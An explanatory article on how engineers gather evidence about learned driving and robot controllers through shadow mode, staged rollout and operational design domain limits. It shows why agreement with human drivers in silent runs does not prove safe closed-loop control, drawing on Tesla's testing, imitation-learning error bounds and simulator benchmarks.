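# Shadow mode, staged rollout and operational design domain limits for learned controllers

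## Learned controllers and why field evidence stands in for proof

Engineers use shadow mode, staged rollout and operational design domain limits to gather evidence that a machine-learned control system is safe enough to use. These practices are familiar from self-driving cars, but developers also use versions of them for aircraft and industrial plants. Engineers rely on them because nobody can mathematically prove that most such systems are safe before they go into use.

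### Controllers and feedback

A controller, such as a thermostat, is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions. In a car that keeps its own lane, the controller repeatedly turns a camera image into a steering angle. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, this job includes both finding the car's position relative to the lane lines and steering to hold that position.

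Each steering command moves the car, which changes the next camera image, and the controller uses that image to choose the next command. Engineers call this a feedback loop, or closed loop. Feedback lets a controller correct for a gust of wind that no programmer foresaw. It also lets errors build up, because a car that has steered slightly wrong takes its next image from a slightly wrong position.

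Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one turn of the loop as an equation:

next state = s + δ · [ F(s) + B · u(h(s, ξ)) + ε ]

Here s is the state of the vehicle, such as its distance from the lane centre and its heading. F describes how that state changes without control input, ε is the disturbances, and δ is the length of the time step. The camera h turns the state and the surroundings ξ, such as light and weather, into an image. The controller u turns the image into an action, and B translates the action into motion.

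An engineer can write u by hand. Akinwande and colleagues use the example of an aircraft taxiing down a runway, a task similar to keeping a car in its lane. The steering angle is −0.74 times the estimated distance from the centreline, minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error. The minus signs make the aircraft turn back towards the line whichever side it has strayed to. Anyone can read this rule, work out its output for any pair of inputs, and argue about whether 0.74 is a good number. The two estimates are harder to inspect because they come from a neural network (a large formula whose many internal numbers come from training on examples), which extracts them from a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels.

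The network can also do the whole job. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained one at the chip company NVIDIA to turn the raw pixels of a single front camera directly into a steering command. Their only training signal was the steering angle that human drivers had chosen, with no labels for lane markings. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) describes the training data as single video frames, each paired with the human's steering command, plus altered frames paired with commands that steer the car back to the middle of the lane. The altered frames make sense because good drivers leave few recordings of recovering from mistakes. The finished network had nine layers, with no clear boundary between image processing and steering control, and no line where an engineer could look up the counterpart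 of 0.74.

A learned controller is one whose mapping from sensor data to actions, or a decisive part of that mapping, was learned in training rather than written by a programmer. The taxiing aircraft's controller qualifies even though its last step is a hand-written formula, because an error in the learned position estimate makes the aircraft steer wrongly. The car industry is moving towards fully learned controllers. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces a shift from rule-based software to "large driving models" that map raw sensor input directly to driving actions, and its examples include recent versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

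While engineers assess a learned controller, a trusted controller often stays in charge of the machine. The trusted controller may be a human driver or pilot, or an older control system with a long record. The word "trusted" describes its role in the assessment and doesn't imply that it is perfect, since human drivers can fill this role and they sometimes crash.

### Why a proof is hard to obtain

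*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three things a formal proof needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a precise statement of the property to prove. A verifier, which is a program that searches for proofs, then checks whether the property holds. For a camera-driven network on a public road, all three inputs cause problems. Some properties of the whole car are easy to state, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object while moving. But no one can specify in terms of pixels which images contain a pedestrian, so no one can say exactly what it would mean for the part of the network that detects pedestrians to be correct. The environment is even harder to specify. Seshia and colleagues argue that in rush-hour city traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. An engineer can use a cautious model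 that permits anything that might conceivably happen, but the verifier then reports so many impossible crashes that its output is useless. The network itself is also too large to verify with traditional tools, which need too much computation to handle networks of realistic size, according to *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025).

There has been progress on the last of these. Akinwande and colleagues studied a simulated car that must brake for one stationary obstacle. The car's state consists of its distance and speed, and its camera produces grey images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the possible starting conditions into 10,000 cells, proved that the car always stops in time in 6,536 of them, and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. The best earlier method had left 38% of the cells unresolved. The computation took 1,043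 hours on an H100, a data-centre AI chip. On a colour version of the task, they had resolved a little over 80% after 550 hours.

That is still far from verifying a car on a city street, and faster computers would solve only part of the problem. A verifier cannot analyze h in the equation above, the real camera looking at the real world, because nobody has a formula for it. Akinwande and colleagues therefore replace the camera with a second neural network that generates the image the camera would probably have taken. Their proof covers the car with this substitute camera, and they state that there is no formal guarantee that it matches the real one. Even with a perfect verifier, someone would still have to measure how well the substitute's images match the real camera's on the road.

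Regulators have drawn much the same conclusion. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, the first European framework for approving automated driving systems. Since no laboratory can fully check how such a system will behave in traffic, the regulation limits where the system may operate, tests its overall behaviour in chosen scenarios, and relies on road testing and surveillance that continue after sale. Eriksson argues that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty and makes the public subjects in an experiment without a clear end. The first worldwide rules for fully autonomous vehicles follow a similar pattern. A United Nations body adopted them on 24 June 2026, to take effect in January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), they require manufacturers to test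 rigorously, submit their safety management to audit and monitor their systems continuously.

### The three practices and their claims

In shadow mode, the learned controller receives live sensor data while the trusted controller acts. Engineers log the learned controller's outputs but don't send them to the steering or brakes. They use shadow mode to try to show that the learned controller would have acted well.

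An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, hours) that developers design a system for and confine it to. They claim that the system works under these conditions.

In a staged rollout, the operator expands use in steps and takes each step only if the evidence from earlier ones is good enough. The operator reasons that the controller has worked so far, so the next step is acceptable.

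A proof would make all three claims unnecessary. Without one, each claim rests on a different assumption that could be wrong. Shadow mode logs come from drives that the learned controller did not control. An operational design domain (ODD) helps only if it specifies the right conditions and a person or system detects when they no longer hold. A staged rollout assumes that past performance predicts future performance, but serious accidents are rare enough that a clean record may only reflect too little driving. Developers usually combine the three practices, which helps to the extent that the assumptions do not fail together.

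### Who is driving

To judge any road record, a reader has to know who was responsible for what, because a million miles with a human ready to take over are different evidence from a million miles with an empty driver's seat. The common shorthand for this division of responsibility is the SAE level. SAE International, an engineering association that writes technical standards, bases the levels on the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens. It does not include choosing the destination. The levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a human could drive), and most of the argument about learned controllers concerns the middle ones. Systems at Levels 2 to 4 operate within a limited operational design domain (ODD).

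| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over after a failure or at the edge of the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | System | Human driver | Human driver, immediately |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human, when the system requests it or a failure is evident |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System, which can bring the car to a safe stop |

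At Level 2, the driver has to notice the system's mistakes without prompting. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must respond to an alert, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after giving it. A feature that drives through motorway traffic jams is one example. At Level 4, everyone on board is a passenger. The usual example is a robotaxi confined to a geofence, a map boundary it may not cross.

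The SAE levels record how the manufacturer intended to divide the work between the driver and the system, though people often misread them as grades of quality. Under SAE's definitions, a Level 2 driver who is looking at a phone is still the driver. The level also doesn't depend on how much of the software is learned. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a growing class of products in which one large network does most of the driving in complex surroundings while a human supervises. These are Level 2 systems, though marketers often call them "Level 2+" or "Level 2++".

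Robotaxi companies aim for driverless operation, in which no one in the vehicle is expected to take over. Before that, they use a safety driver. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' draft rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (January 2026), call this person a test driver, meaning someone in the driver's seat who monitors the road and the system and can take over the driving immediately. A safety driver works on the manufacturer's behalf, testing a system intended for Level 3 or above, unlike the owner of a Level 2 car, who looks the same from outside. This arrangement, called supervised testing, prevents crashes because the driver can intervene, but those interventions leave some doubt about what the system would have done alone.

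After the safety driver is removed, people may still help the vehicle remotely. SAE International distinguishes remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers or brakes in real time, from remote assistance, in which the person only gives information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. In one SAE example, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

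Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the robotaxi company's remote assistants answer requests from the car, whose software can reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43 cars, so they could not have watched every car continuously. One exception to this advisory role was a special response team in the United States that could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven American operators in 2026, argues in a report that a car with nobody at the wheel needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. This seems right, since a car without a backup has no one in it to catch a remote assistant's bad answer.

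### Safety cases and recalls

Developers usually present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, for example that a robotaxi service poses no unreasonable risk on certain streets in daylight. Narrower claims support it, perhaps that the car detects pedestrians and that it stops safely if a sensor fails. The developer backs each one with test results, driving logs or records of drills, and the three practices supply much of this material. Critics can then challenge a particular step in the argument, which is harder to do with a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously. California now requires a safety case from companies that want to deploy autonomous vehicles, under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize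 Trucks and Transit* (2026). The January draft lists what the safety case should contain, including the ODD, the methods for finding unforeseen dangerous scenarios, and the delay on the link to remote assistants.

Sometimes the argument turns out to be wrong after the vehicles are on the road. In the United States, the manufacturer may then have to recall them. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, a recall is required when a vehicle fails to meet a federal safety standard or has a safety-related defect. The manufacturer must notify NHTSA and the owners, and fix the problem.

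A company can carry out a recall for a software defect by sending cars an update to download. Bloomberg Law's *Over the Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers* explains that the company must still send owners a letter by first-class mail, even if their cars have already received the new software. An update that makes a reasonably safe system safer is not a recall, according to Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre. Recalls are therefore a poor measure of how often a company changes its software, but they are a useful public record of faults that posed an unreasonable risk.

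Recalls can also be very small. A California State Assembly account describes one that covered three vehicles belonging to the developer Pony.ai. A software error had switched off the automated driving system in one of them, which then hit barriers in the road. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately after the crash, NHTSA accepted the correction as a sufficient remedy, and the cars did not have to be taken off the road permanently.

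## Shadow mode: what is run, logged and compared

In shadow mode, a learned controller runs without controlling the system, and engineers compare its logged outputs with what the trusted controller did. In a car, the trusted controller is usually the human driver, and in an aircraft it is the pilot.

Pauly, a partner at the law firm Linklaters, wrote in May 2019 that companies use the comparison to find unusual situations and to demonstrate safety. Pauly also noted that no regulatory or technical standards for shadow mode existed at the time. Each company therefore had to decide what to log and what to count as an error.

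### One silent run, step by step

In a silent run, the learned controller runs on the car's computer and receives the same live camera images and other sensor readings as the software that controls the car. The run therefore also tests whether the learned controller copes with late or missing data. Blocking its commands is not enough to make the run harmless, because it could still use so much processor time that it slows the software that controls the car.

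Next, engineers need a rule for what counts as disagreement. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, a study of software upgrades for simulated robots, write the comparison as:

Δ(t) = d( y_old(t), y_new(t) )

Here y_old is the output of the version in control at time t, y_new is the output of the silent version, and d measures how far apart they are. For steering, d could be the difference between the two steering angles, and engineers might log a disagreement whenever it stays above five degrees for half a second. With a looser threshold, they would log fewer trivial disagreements but miss more real errors.

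A disagreement between the software and the driver doesn't show which was wrong. Vanian (2016) reports in *How Tesla Is Rolling Out Self-Driving Cars* that Sterling Anderson, then director of Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance programme, said cars on Autopilot kept closer to the lane centre than human drivers did. A rule that treated the human's path as correct would have scored the software lower for keeping closer to the centre.

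Software in the car uses conditions called triggers to select which driving data to upload, because uploading all of it would be wasteful. Tesla described such triggers at an investor event in April 2019, according to a viewer's notes in *Tesla Live Stream*, a forum thread started by the user kiddz. The notes attribute the approach to the idea that a neural network needs the right kind of examples more than huge numbers of similar ones.

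The choice of triggers also limits which errors engineers can find. Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’* describes cars that log only the moments when Autopilot would have acted. Engineers can find false alarms in such a log, but to find dangers the software missed, they also need the cars to upload moments when the driver brakes hard, swerves or crashes.

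Finally, a person reviews the recording and judges whether the software, the driver, both or neither responded well. Pauly explains that in Europe, data linked to a vehicle identification number count as personal data, and that a manufacturer must process any safety-relevant data available to it. A company therefore can't collect evidence of a hazard and leave it unreviewed.

### Practices that resemble shadow mode

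| Practice | Input to the learned controller | What happens to its output | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recorded data | Engineers score it | Nobody, since the drive is over |
| Shadow mode | Live data | It goes into a log | Trusted controller |
| Advisory mode | Live data | A human sees or hears it | Human, who may follow it |
| Supervised testing | Live data | It moves the machine | Learned controller, while a human watches |
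| Limited live release | Live data | It moves a small part of the fleet | Learned controller, with or without supervision |

One car can run different features in shadow, advisory and supervised modes at the same time, so it makes more sense to ask which features are in shadow mode than whether the car is. In 2017, Tesla put automatic emergency braking into shadow mode on some new cars but left collision warnings and Autosteer active, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Temporarily Turns Off Automatic Emergency Braking For Newer Models*. The warnings were advisory because the driver had to respond to them, while Autosteer turned the wheel under the driver's supervision.

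Advisory mode also produces different evidence, because the software can influence the people it is compared with. A driver who brakes after hearing a warning, or a plant operator who follows advice on a screen, is no longer an independent standard for judging the software.

The term "shadow" can also mislead. DeKort (2019), in *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, an article in an SAE magazine, uses "shadow driving" for supervised testing, in which a human in the driver's seat lets go of the wheel and cedes control. DeKort criticises this testing for relying on the human to react fast enough to prevent harm. The criticism doesn't apply to shadow mode, because the software being tested doesn't control the vehicle.

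Log replay, which runs software on stored driving records, is closer to shadow mode. *Tesla Tests Self-Driving Functions with Secret Updates to Its Customers' Cars* reports that Tesla's engineers first tried new software in replay and, if it did well, silently installed it in customers' cars. Replay lets engineers test two versions on exactly the same drive, while shadow mode adds new roads and the delays and sensor faults of real cars. Both are open-loop evaluations, meaning that the software's choices don't affect the input it receives next, so a good score in either can mislead.

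In a limited live release, the new software acts, but only for some users. Errors then have physical effects, whereas in shadow mode a false braking command would only be logged. Tesla tested its Full Self-Driving software in a limited live release in 2021. Customers supervised it on public roads, where other developers used trained drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s handling of braking bug in public self-driving test raises alarms* (2021). A Tesla recall bulletin describes a communication error in one 2021 software release that could set off false collision warnings and emergency braking.

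### What Tesla said it would count

Anderson described Tesla's silent testing at a conference in May 2016. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Director Makes Several Interesting Comments*, the company would often install an "inert" feature on all its cars worldwide, without the owners knowing, and watch how it performed over tens of millions of miles. Vanian reports from the same talk that cars with the necessary hardware had driven about 780 million miles, around 100 million of them with Autopilot on. Neither figure is a count of shadow-mode miles, since the first includes all driving in those cars and the second covers driving in which the software was steering.

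In October 2016, Tesla promised that every new car would carry cameras, sensors and a computer intended for full self-driving, and that a new neural network would run in shadow mode. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reports that chief executive Elon Musk said the cars would gather data on when the system might have avoided or caused accidents. Musk hoped to show regulators a statistically significant benefit before letting the system act. The Verge's *Tesla’s new Autopilot will run in ‘shadow mode’* (2016) reports that the statistics would cover false positives (actions the situation didn't call for) and false negatives (failures to act when action was needed). This was a demanding promise, because an honest count would include the accidents the software would have caused.

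Some silent runs were much too short for a convincing comparison with human drivers. According to the blog Nerd Vittles, Musk tweeted on 16 January 2017 that Autopilot was downloading to the new cars in "non-actuating mode" and might begin to act by the end of the week. A few days can expose glaring faults but are unlikely to yield enough crashes for that comparison.

Emergency braking took longer. Cars built from late October 2016 lacked the feature, which had been standard on earlier ones, and some owners waited as long as six months for it, according to Consumer Reports. Tesla had to rewrite and validate the software for the new hardware. The electric-car news site Electrek reported that the company wanted to get the false-positive rate as low as possible before releasing it. The version released in April 2017 worked only up to 28 miles per hour. By July, a later update had restored braking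 at highway speeds (Korosec, 2017, *Tesla Model S Is Once Again the Top Car in Its Class*).

When Tesla changed the hardware again in 2017, it turned off emergency braking in the affected cars. The company told Consumer Reports that the feature would run in shadow mode and "register how the feature would perform if it were activated". Jalopnik reported that this was expected to last about six weeks.

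These delays show that shadow mode can carry a safety risk, because emergency braking can't prevent a crash while it runs silently. Consumer Reports objected that Tesla was selling expensive cars without a protection that was standard on a $20,000 Toyota Corolla. Tesla answered that releasing safety features before they were ready would be morally wrong. Settling the argument would require knowing how many crashes the unfinished system would have prevented and how many needless stops it would have made, but Tesla's replies in the Consumer Reports article include neither number.

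Tesla described shadow mode most fully in a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles about its testing from 30 November 2016 to 1 December 2017. Automotive Testing Technology International quotes the letter at length. Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing features in shadow mode, and that it compared these features with its existing Autopilot and with customers' driving. It also said it drew on billions of miles of driving data.

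The company did not test any car in autonomous mode on California's public roads in 2017, so it had no disengagements to report. A disengagement occurs when the automated system gives up control or the test driver takes over. Shadow-mode driving produces no disengagements, however badly the software would have driven. The quoted passages describe the method and the amount of data but don't give the number of false positives or false negatives.

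By 2019 Tesla said it could shadow test many millions of miles a day, according to Axios' *How to train a self-driving car*. Axios questioned whether data from customers' cars were better for training than data from more deliberate tests, and several experts it consulted wanted independent assessment of every company's safety claims. The Verge's *Tesla will regularly release data about the safety of Autopilot* describes Musk's earlier promise of quarterly safety reports. Those reports were to cover Autopilot in use as a driver assistance feature, and crash figures for a human-supervised system can't replace a count of the errors a system makes in shadow mode.

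### Counting false alarms in emergency braking

Even a company that published its entire log would have trouble producing the promised count. Suppose a hypothetical fleet drives 100 million miles with emergency braking in shadow mode. Tesla's cars would have needed about six weeks to do this at the 2016 rate CleanTechnica reports, a million miles every ten hours. Suppose also that the drivers have 100 crashes and the system triggers 10,000 times, with 80 of those triggers coming just before separate crashes.

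The system therefore gave no signal before 20 of the crashes. The other 9,920 triggers ended without a collision. Nobody can tell from the list of triggers alone whether each was a false alarm, perhaps caused by a metal sign above the road, or a real danger that the driver avoided by braking or swerving a moment later.

If all 9,920 were false alarms, the system would have braked needlessly 124 times for each crash it anticipated, and a car driven 10,000 miles a year would brake needlessly about once a year. Electrek points out that a false activation of emergency braking can be just as dangerous as a failure to brake in time, so the company would need to know how many of the 9,920 were false alarms before switching the system on.

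Reviewers can narrow the range by watching a random sample. Suppose they watch 500 of the 9,920 recordings and classify 400 as false alarms, 80 as real dangers and 20 as unclear. That suggests about 7,900 false alarms in the full set, with a sampling error of roughly 350 either way. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error but would not resolve the unclear cases.

The reviewers also have to agree on what a false alarm is. According to a description reproduced by Electrek, Tesla's emergency braking acts at the last possible moment and doesn't engage while the driver could still steer clear. In shadow mode, the silent system might trigger before the driver steers around a stopped lorry. One reviewer could reasonably call this a resolved danger because the lorry was a real hazard, while another could call it a false alarm because, by Tesla's rule, the system should have waited.

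Even with agreed labels, a company could make the same results sound excellent or terrible by choosing which rate to report. In this example, it could report the same 9,920 events as at most one false activation per 10,000 miles, or say that up to 99.2% of activations were false.

The system might not have prevented all 80 crashes that followed a trigger, because a trigger a fifth of a second before impact leaves little time to slow down, and braking may not help a car that another vehicle hits from behind. With only 100 crashes in the sample, the true share preceded by a trigger could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The 20 misses include only dangers that ended in a crash. If the system did not trigger for a child in the road and the driver stopped in time, the event would appear in the log only if the driver's braking set off an upload.

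### How much silent runs add to earlier tests

Qin and colleagues tried to measure what shadow mode finds after other tests have been run. They used a simulated robot arm that could grasp, align and place objects. For each of these three skills they prepared six harmless upgrades and eight faulty ones, 42 in all. The faults included changed input formats, excessive permissions, erratic behaviour and weakened recovery after a failure.

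Each upgrade was first checked for compatibility with the rest of the system, then tested in an isolated "sandbox" with added disturbances, and then run in shadow mode beside the active version. Once an upgrade took control, the system kept monitoring it and could restore the old version. With this full process, no upgrade that took control behaved unsafely. When the researchers installed every upgrade immediately, an average of 60% of those active in the final round led to unsafe behaviour.

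Sandbox tests found 60% of the regressions detected before activation, and shadow runs found the other 40%. A regression is any way the new version behaves worse than the old one. The sandbox tests missed every case of retry instability, in which the arm keeps repeating failed actions, while shadow runs found about eight cases per repetition of the experiment.

The 40% is a share of detections, so it does not mean that shadow mode caught 40% of the faulty upgrades. One faulty upgrade could produce several detections, and each repetition yielded more than 70, although the pool contained only 24 faulty upgrades.

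Removing the shadow stage raised the rate of unsafe activations from zero to 6.2%. Removing the sandbox raised it to 12.5%, and removing monitoring after activation raised it to 10.4%. Qin and colleagues calculated these figures from recordings of the full process. They report that partial re-runs agreed to within two percentage points, but elsewhere they list independent re-runs as future work.

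These numbers may not transfer to cars. The researchers designed the faults, partly to match the categories their checks covered, and made the upgrades by adjusting settings and control logic. The study therefore does not test how well shadow runs find unexpected faults in a newly trained network. The "live" inputs also came from a simulator, though Qin and colleagues acknowledge that shadow mode should help to detect the gap between simulation and reality.

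Qin and colleagues describe the shadow version as running in a parallel simulator, where a failed grasp can lead to another attempt and the researchers can watch what follows. A silent controller in a car lacks this advantage, because when it outputs a braking command, the car still does what the driver directs and the log doesn't show what braking would have led to.

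## Why agreement in shadow mode does not show safe control

Suppose a learned controller has run silently in a fleet for months, and its steering and braking have nearly always matched what the drivers did. It is tempting to conclude that it could take over. Written out, the argument is:

1. The drivers drove safely.
2. In the situations the drivers met, the learned controller chose nearly the same actions.
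3. The learned controller will meet the same situations when it drives.
4. Other road users will treat it as they treated the drivers.
5. Small differences between its actions and the drivers' will have small effects.
6. So the learned controller will drive safely.

A shadow log is evidence for line 2 but not for lines 3 to 5, which concern what happens once the learned controller acts, because in shadow mode it never acts. Shadow mode is an open-loop test, and the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists what such tests can't measure: accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, and the ability to recover. Closed-loop evaluation addresses this gap by scoring a controller on the situations that its own actions produce.

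### A car that drifts two centimetres per step

Suppose a controller steers ten times a second. Each of its commands would put the car 2 cm further to the right than the driver's command, and it never corrects for this. In shadow mode the driver keeps the car centred, so every camera image is taken from the middle of the lane. An hour of driving produces 36,000 log entries, each with an error of 2 cm.

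When the same controller drives, each step starts from where the last one ended, so errors add up. After 10 seconds the car is 2 m off course. A 1.8 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after a little over four seconds.

A second controller has the same fault but also steers back by a tenth of its distance from the centre at each step. One equation covers both:

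next offset = offset + 2 cm − k · offset

For the drifting controller k is 0, and for the second one it is 0.1. The second car settles 20 cm from the centre, where the correction cancels the drift, and stays in its lane indefinitely. In shadow mode the offset is always close to zero, so k · offset is close to zero for both controllers. They produce the same log, and more well-centred driving wouldn't distinguish them. Real drivers wander a little, which gives engineers some information about k near the centre but almost none about how the software would respond a metre away. NVIDIA's altered training frames, which came with commands to steer back to the middle, taught a network to make this correction.

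The direction of the errors also matters. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) points out that random errors may only make a car weave slightly around the right path, while a lasting bias to one side inevitably ends in a crash. Both kinds of error can have the same average size.

### How fast errors can grow

In shadow mode, the car's offset in the example is 2 cm at each of the 100 steps, which adds up to 2 m. When the controller is driving, the offset grows by 2 cm each step until it reaches 200 cm, and the total is 101 m. Doubling the number of steps doubles the shadow-mode total but roughly quadruples the total when the controller is driving.

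Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound with this shape for controllers that learn by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T² · ε

J is the expected total cost of a drive of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. T is squared because the learner might make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and that mistake might take it to unfamiliar states, where it keeps making mistakes for up to T more steps.

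A one-minute drive at ten steps a second has 600 steps. With one mistake per thousand steps, the expected number of bad steps would be 0.6 if each mistake affected only one step. The bound allows 360. For a two-minute drive it allows 1,440, which is more than the 1,200 steps in the drive, so it guarantees nothing.

Ross and Bagnell's result is a worst case because it assumes nothing about whether the learner can recover. In some problems the cost does grow with the square of T, but in many tasks it grows more slowly. Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound, in which the extra cost is at most u · T · ε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Where a good driver can recover from any slip within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But ε now refers to the states that the learner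 itself reaches, so someone has to let the learner drive to measure it. Their training method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), does this. It reverses the roles of shadow mode: the learner acts, the expert states what it would have done in each situation that results, and those answers become new training data.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that a different training objective reduces the bound's growth from T² to T without any driving by the learner. This result applies when the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the learner can represent the expert's rule exactly.

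Steering is a harder case because a steering angle can take any value and will almost never match the driver's exactly. If any difference counts as a disagreement, the drifting car has one at every step, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that with such actions the error in control can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with T. This can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die away on their own. In a system they built to be difficult, plain imitation eventually did worse than applying no control. They also found that the problem goes away if the expert's recordings spread widely enough around the usual path, and shrinks if the learner commits to several actions at a time.

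These theorems show that a low disagreement rate on the states the driver visits is compatible with almost any result when the controller drives, unless engineers know more about recovery from errors. They don't predict how a particular car will drive.

### Reweighting the log

Statisticians have a standard tool for estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.) The task is called off-policy evaluation, and the basic formula uses importance weighting:

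V(π) ≈ (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · Rᵢ, where wᵢ = the product over all steps t of π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here μ is the policy that acted, π is the policy under assessment, and Rᵢ is the result of drive i. A drive gets more weight if π would have been more likely than μ to take the actions in it. The estimate converges on the correct value as the number of drives grows, provided that μ has some chance of taking any action that π might take.

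Shadow mode breaks this condition in the cases that matter most. Suppose drivers come up behind a stopped lorry 1,000 times and steer around it every time, while the learned controller would always have braked. The controller gives steering a probability of zero, so all 1,000 weights are zero and so is the estimate. That estimate would mean that the controller is never safe if R is 1 for every drive that ends safely, but that it never crashes if R is 1 for every crash. These conclusions contradict each other because the log contains no information about braking.

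Suppose instead that one driver in 1,000 brakes. The formula is now valid, but that one drive has a weight of 1,000, so the whole estimate depends on how it went. The problem is much worse on long drives. If drivers chose the learned controller's action half the time at each step, independently, they would match it throughout a ten-second stretch about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

The usual way to learn what other actions would lead to is to have the acting policy try them at random. This is acceptable for choosing advertisements on a website but too dangerous for a car in traffic. The alternative is to predict the results with a model, which for driving means a simulator.

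### Open-loop scores against driving in simulators

Codevilla and colleagues tested how well a network's open-loop score, measured on recordings of expert driving, predicts its driving performance. They trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator, varying the network's depth, the training method and the amount of data, from 12 minutes to 80 hours. They also had the networks drive 25 routes in an unfamiliar town. Among the better-scoring half, the correlation between average squared steering error on the recordings and the share of routes completed was only 0.39 in size, where 1 would be a perfect relationship.

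Two of the networks had similar average steering errors, but one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The second network's recorded output showed a large but brief error in a turn, which the average had hidden. Codevilla and colleagues also added up errors over successive steps, which should expose a steady drift, but the correlation didn't improve, so drift seems to have mattered less than the lane example might suggest.

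The correlation rose to 0.77 when the networks were also scored on views from cameras angled 30 degrees to the left and right. This tested how the networks would steer from views the expert's forward camera didn't supply, which gives some information about k. A company could add a similar test to its shadow runs.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared two planners and found that the one that agreed more closely with human drivers drove worse. They tested the planners, which choose the path a car should follow, on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded city driving. PDM-Open, a small network trained to predict the human driver's path, scored 86 out of 100 in the open-loop test, which measures agreement with the human, but only 50 to 54 when it drove. PDM-Closed, which relies on hand-written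 rules, scored 42 in the open-loop test and 92 to 93 when it drove. Part of the reason is that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes.

Researchers have since built better open-loop tests. The most widely used is NAVSIM, which takes a planner's four-second plan from one recorded moment and simulates a car following it. The score depends on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, not on how close the plan is to the human's path. This is sometimes called pseudo-closed-loop evaluation, because it simulates the plan's consequences but never feeds them back to the planner.

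Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in CARLA. Distance from the recorded path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score across seven systems, which is indistinguishable from chance. The NAVSIM score did better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, but with so few systems the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. The systems also differed in their sensors and training data as well as their planning.

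A high rank correlation also shows only which system is better. SparseDriveV2, the best of the eight systems, scored 98.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM's measure of avoiding at-fault collisions, but it completed 70% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. An engineer could reasonably use NAVSIM to choose between two versions of a planner, but not to decide that either is ready for the road.

The latest results make the gap look wider. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading driving models on 269 turns from three photorealistic simulators. On NAVSIM's own turns, the plans of four released models succeeded 86 to 95% of the time. When the same models had to drive turns in closed loop, they passed 9 to 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Recorded human drives passed 88 to 100%. Collisions with other vehicles accounted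 for about a tenth of the failures. Most often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a model meets the same situations as a human when it drives. Inside a junction, one model's plan strayed outside a 1 m wide corridor on 2 to 3% of frames when it started from positions along the human's path, and on 12% when it started from positions the model had reached itself. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports a similar shift for another model, SimLingo, which came much closer to collisions when it drove than the driving in its training data did.

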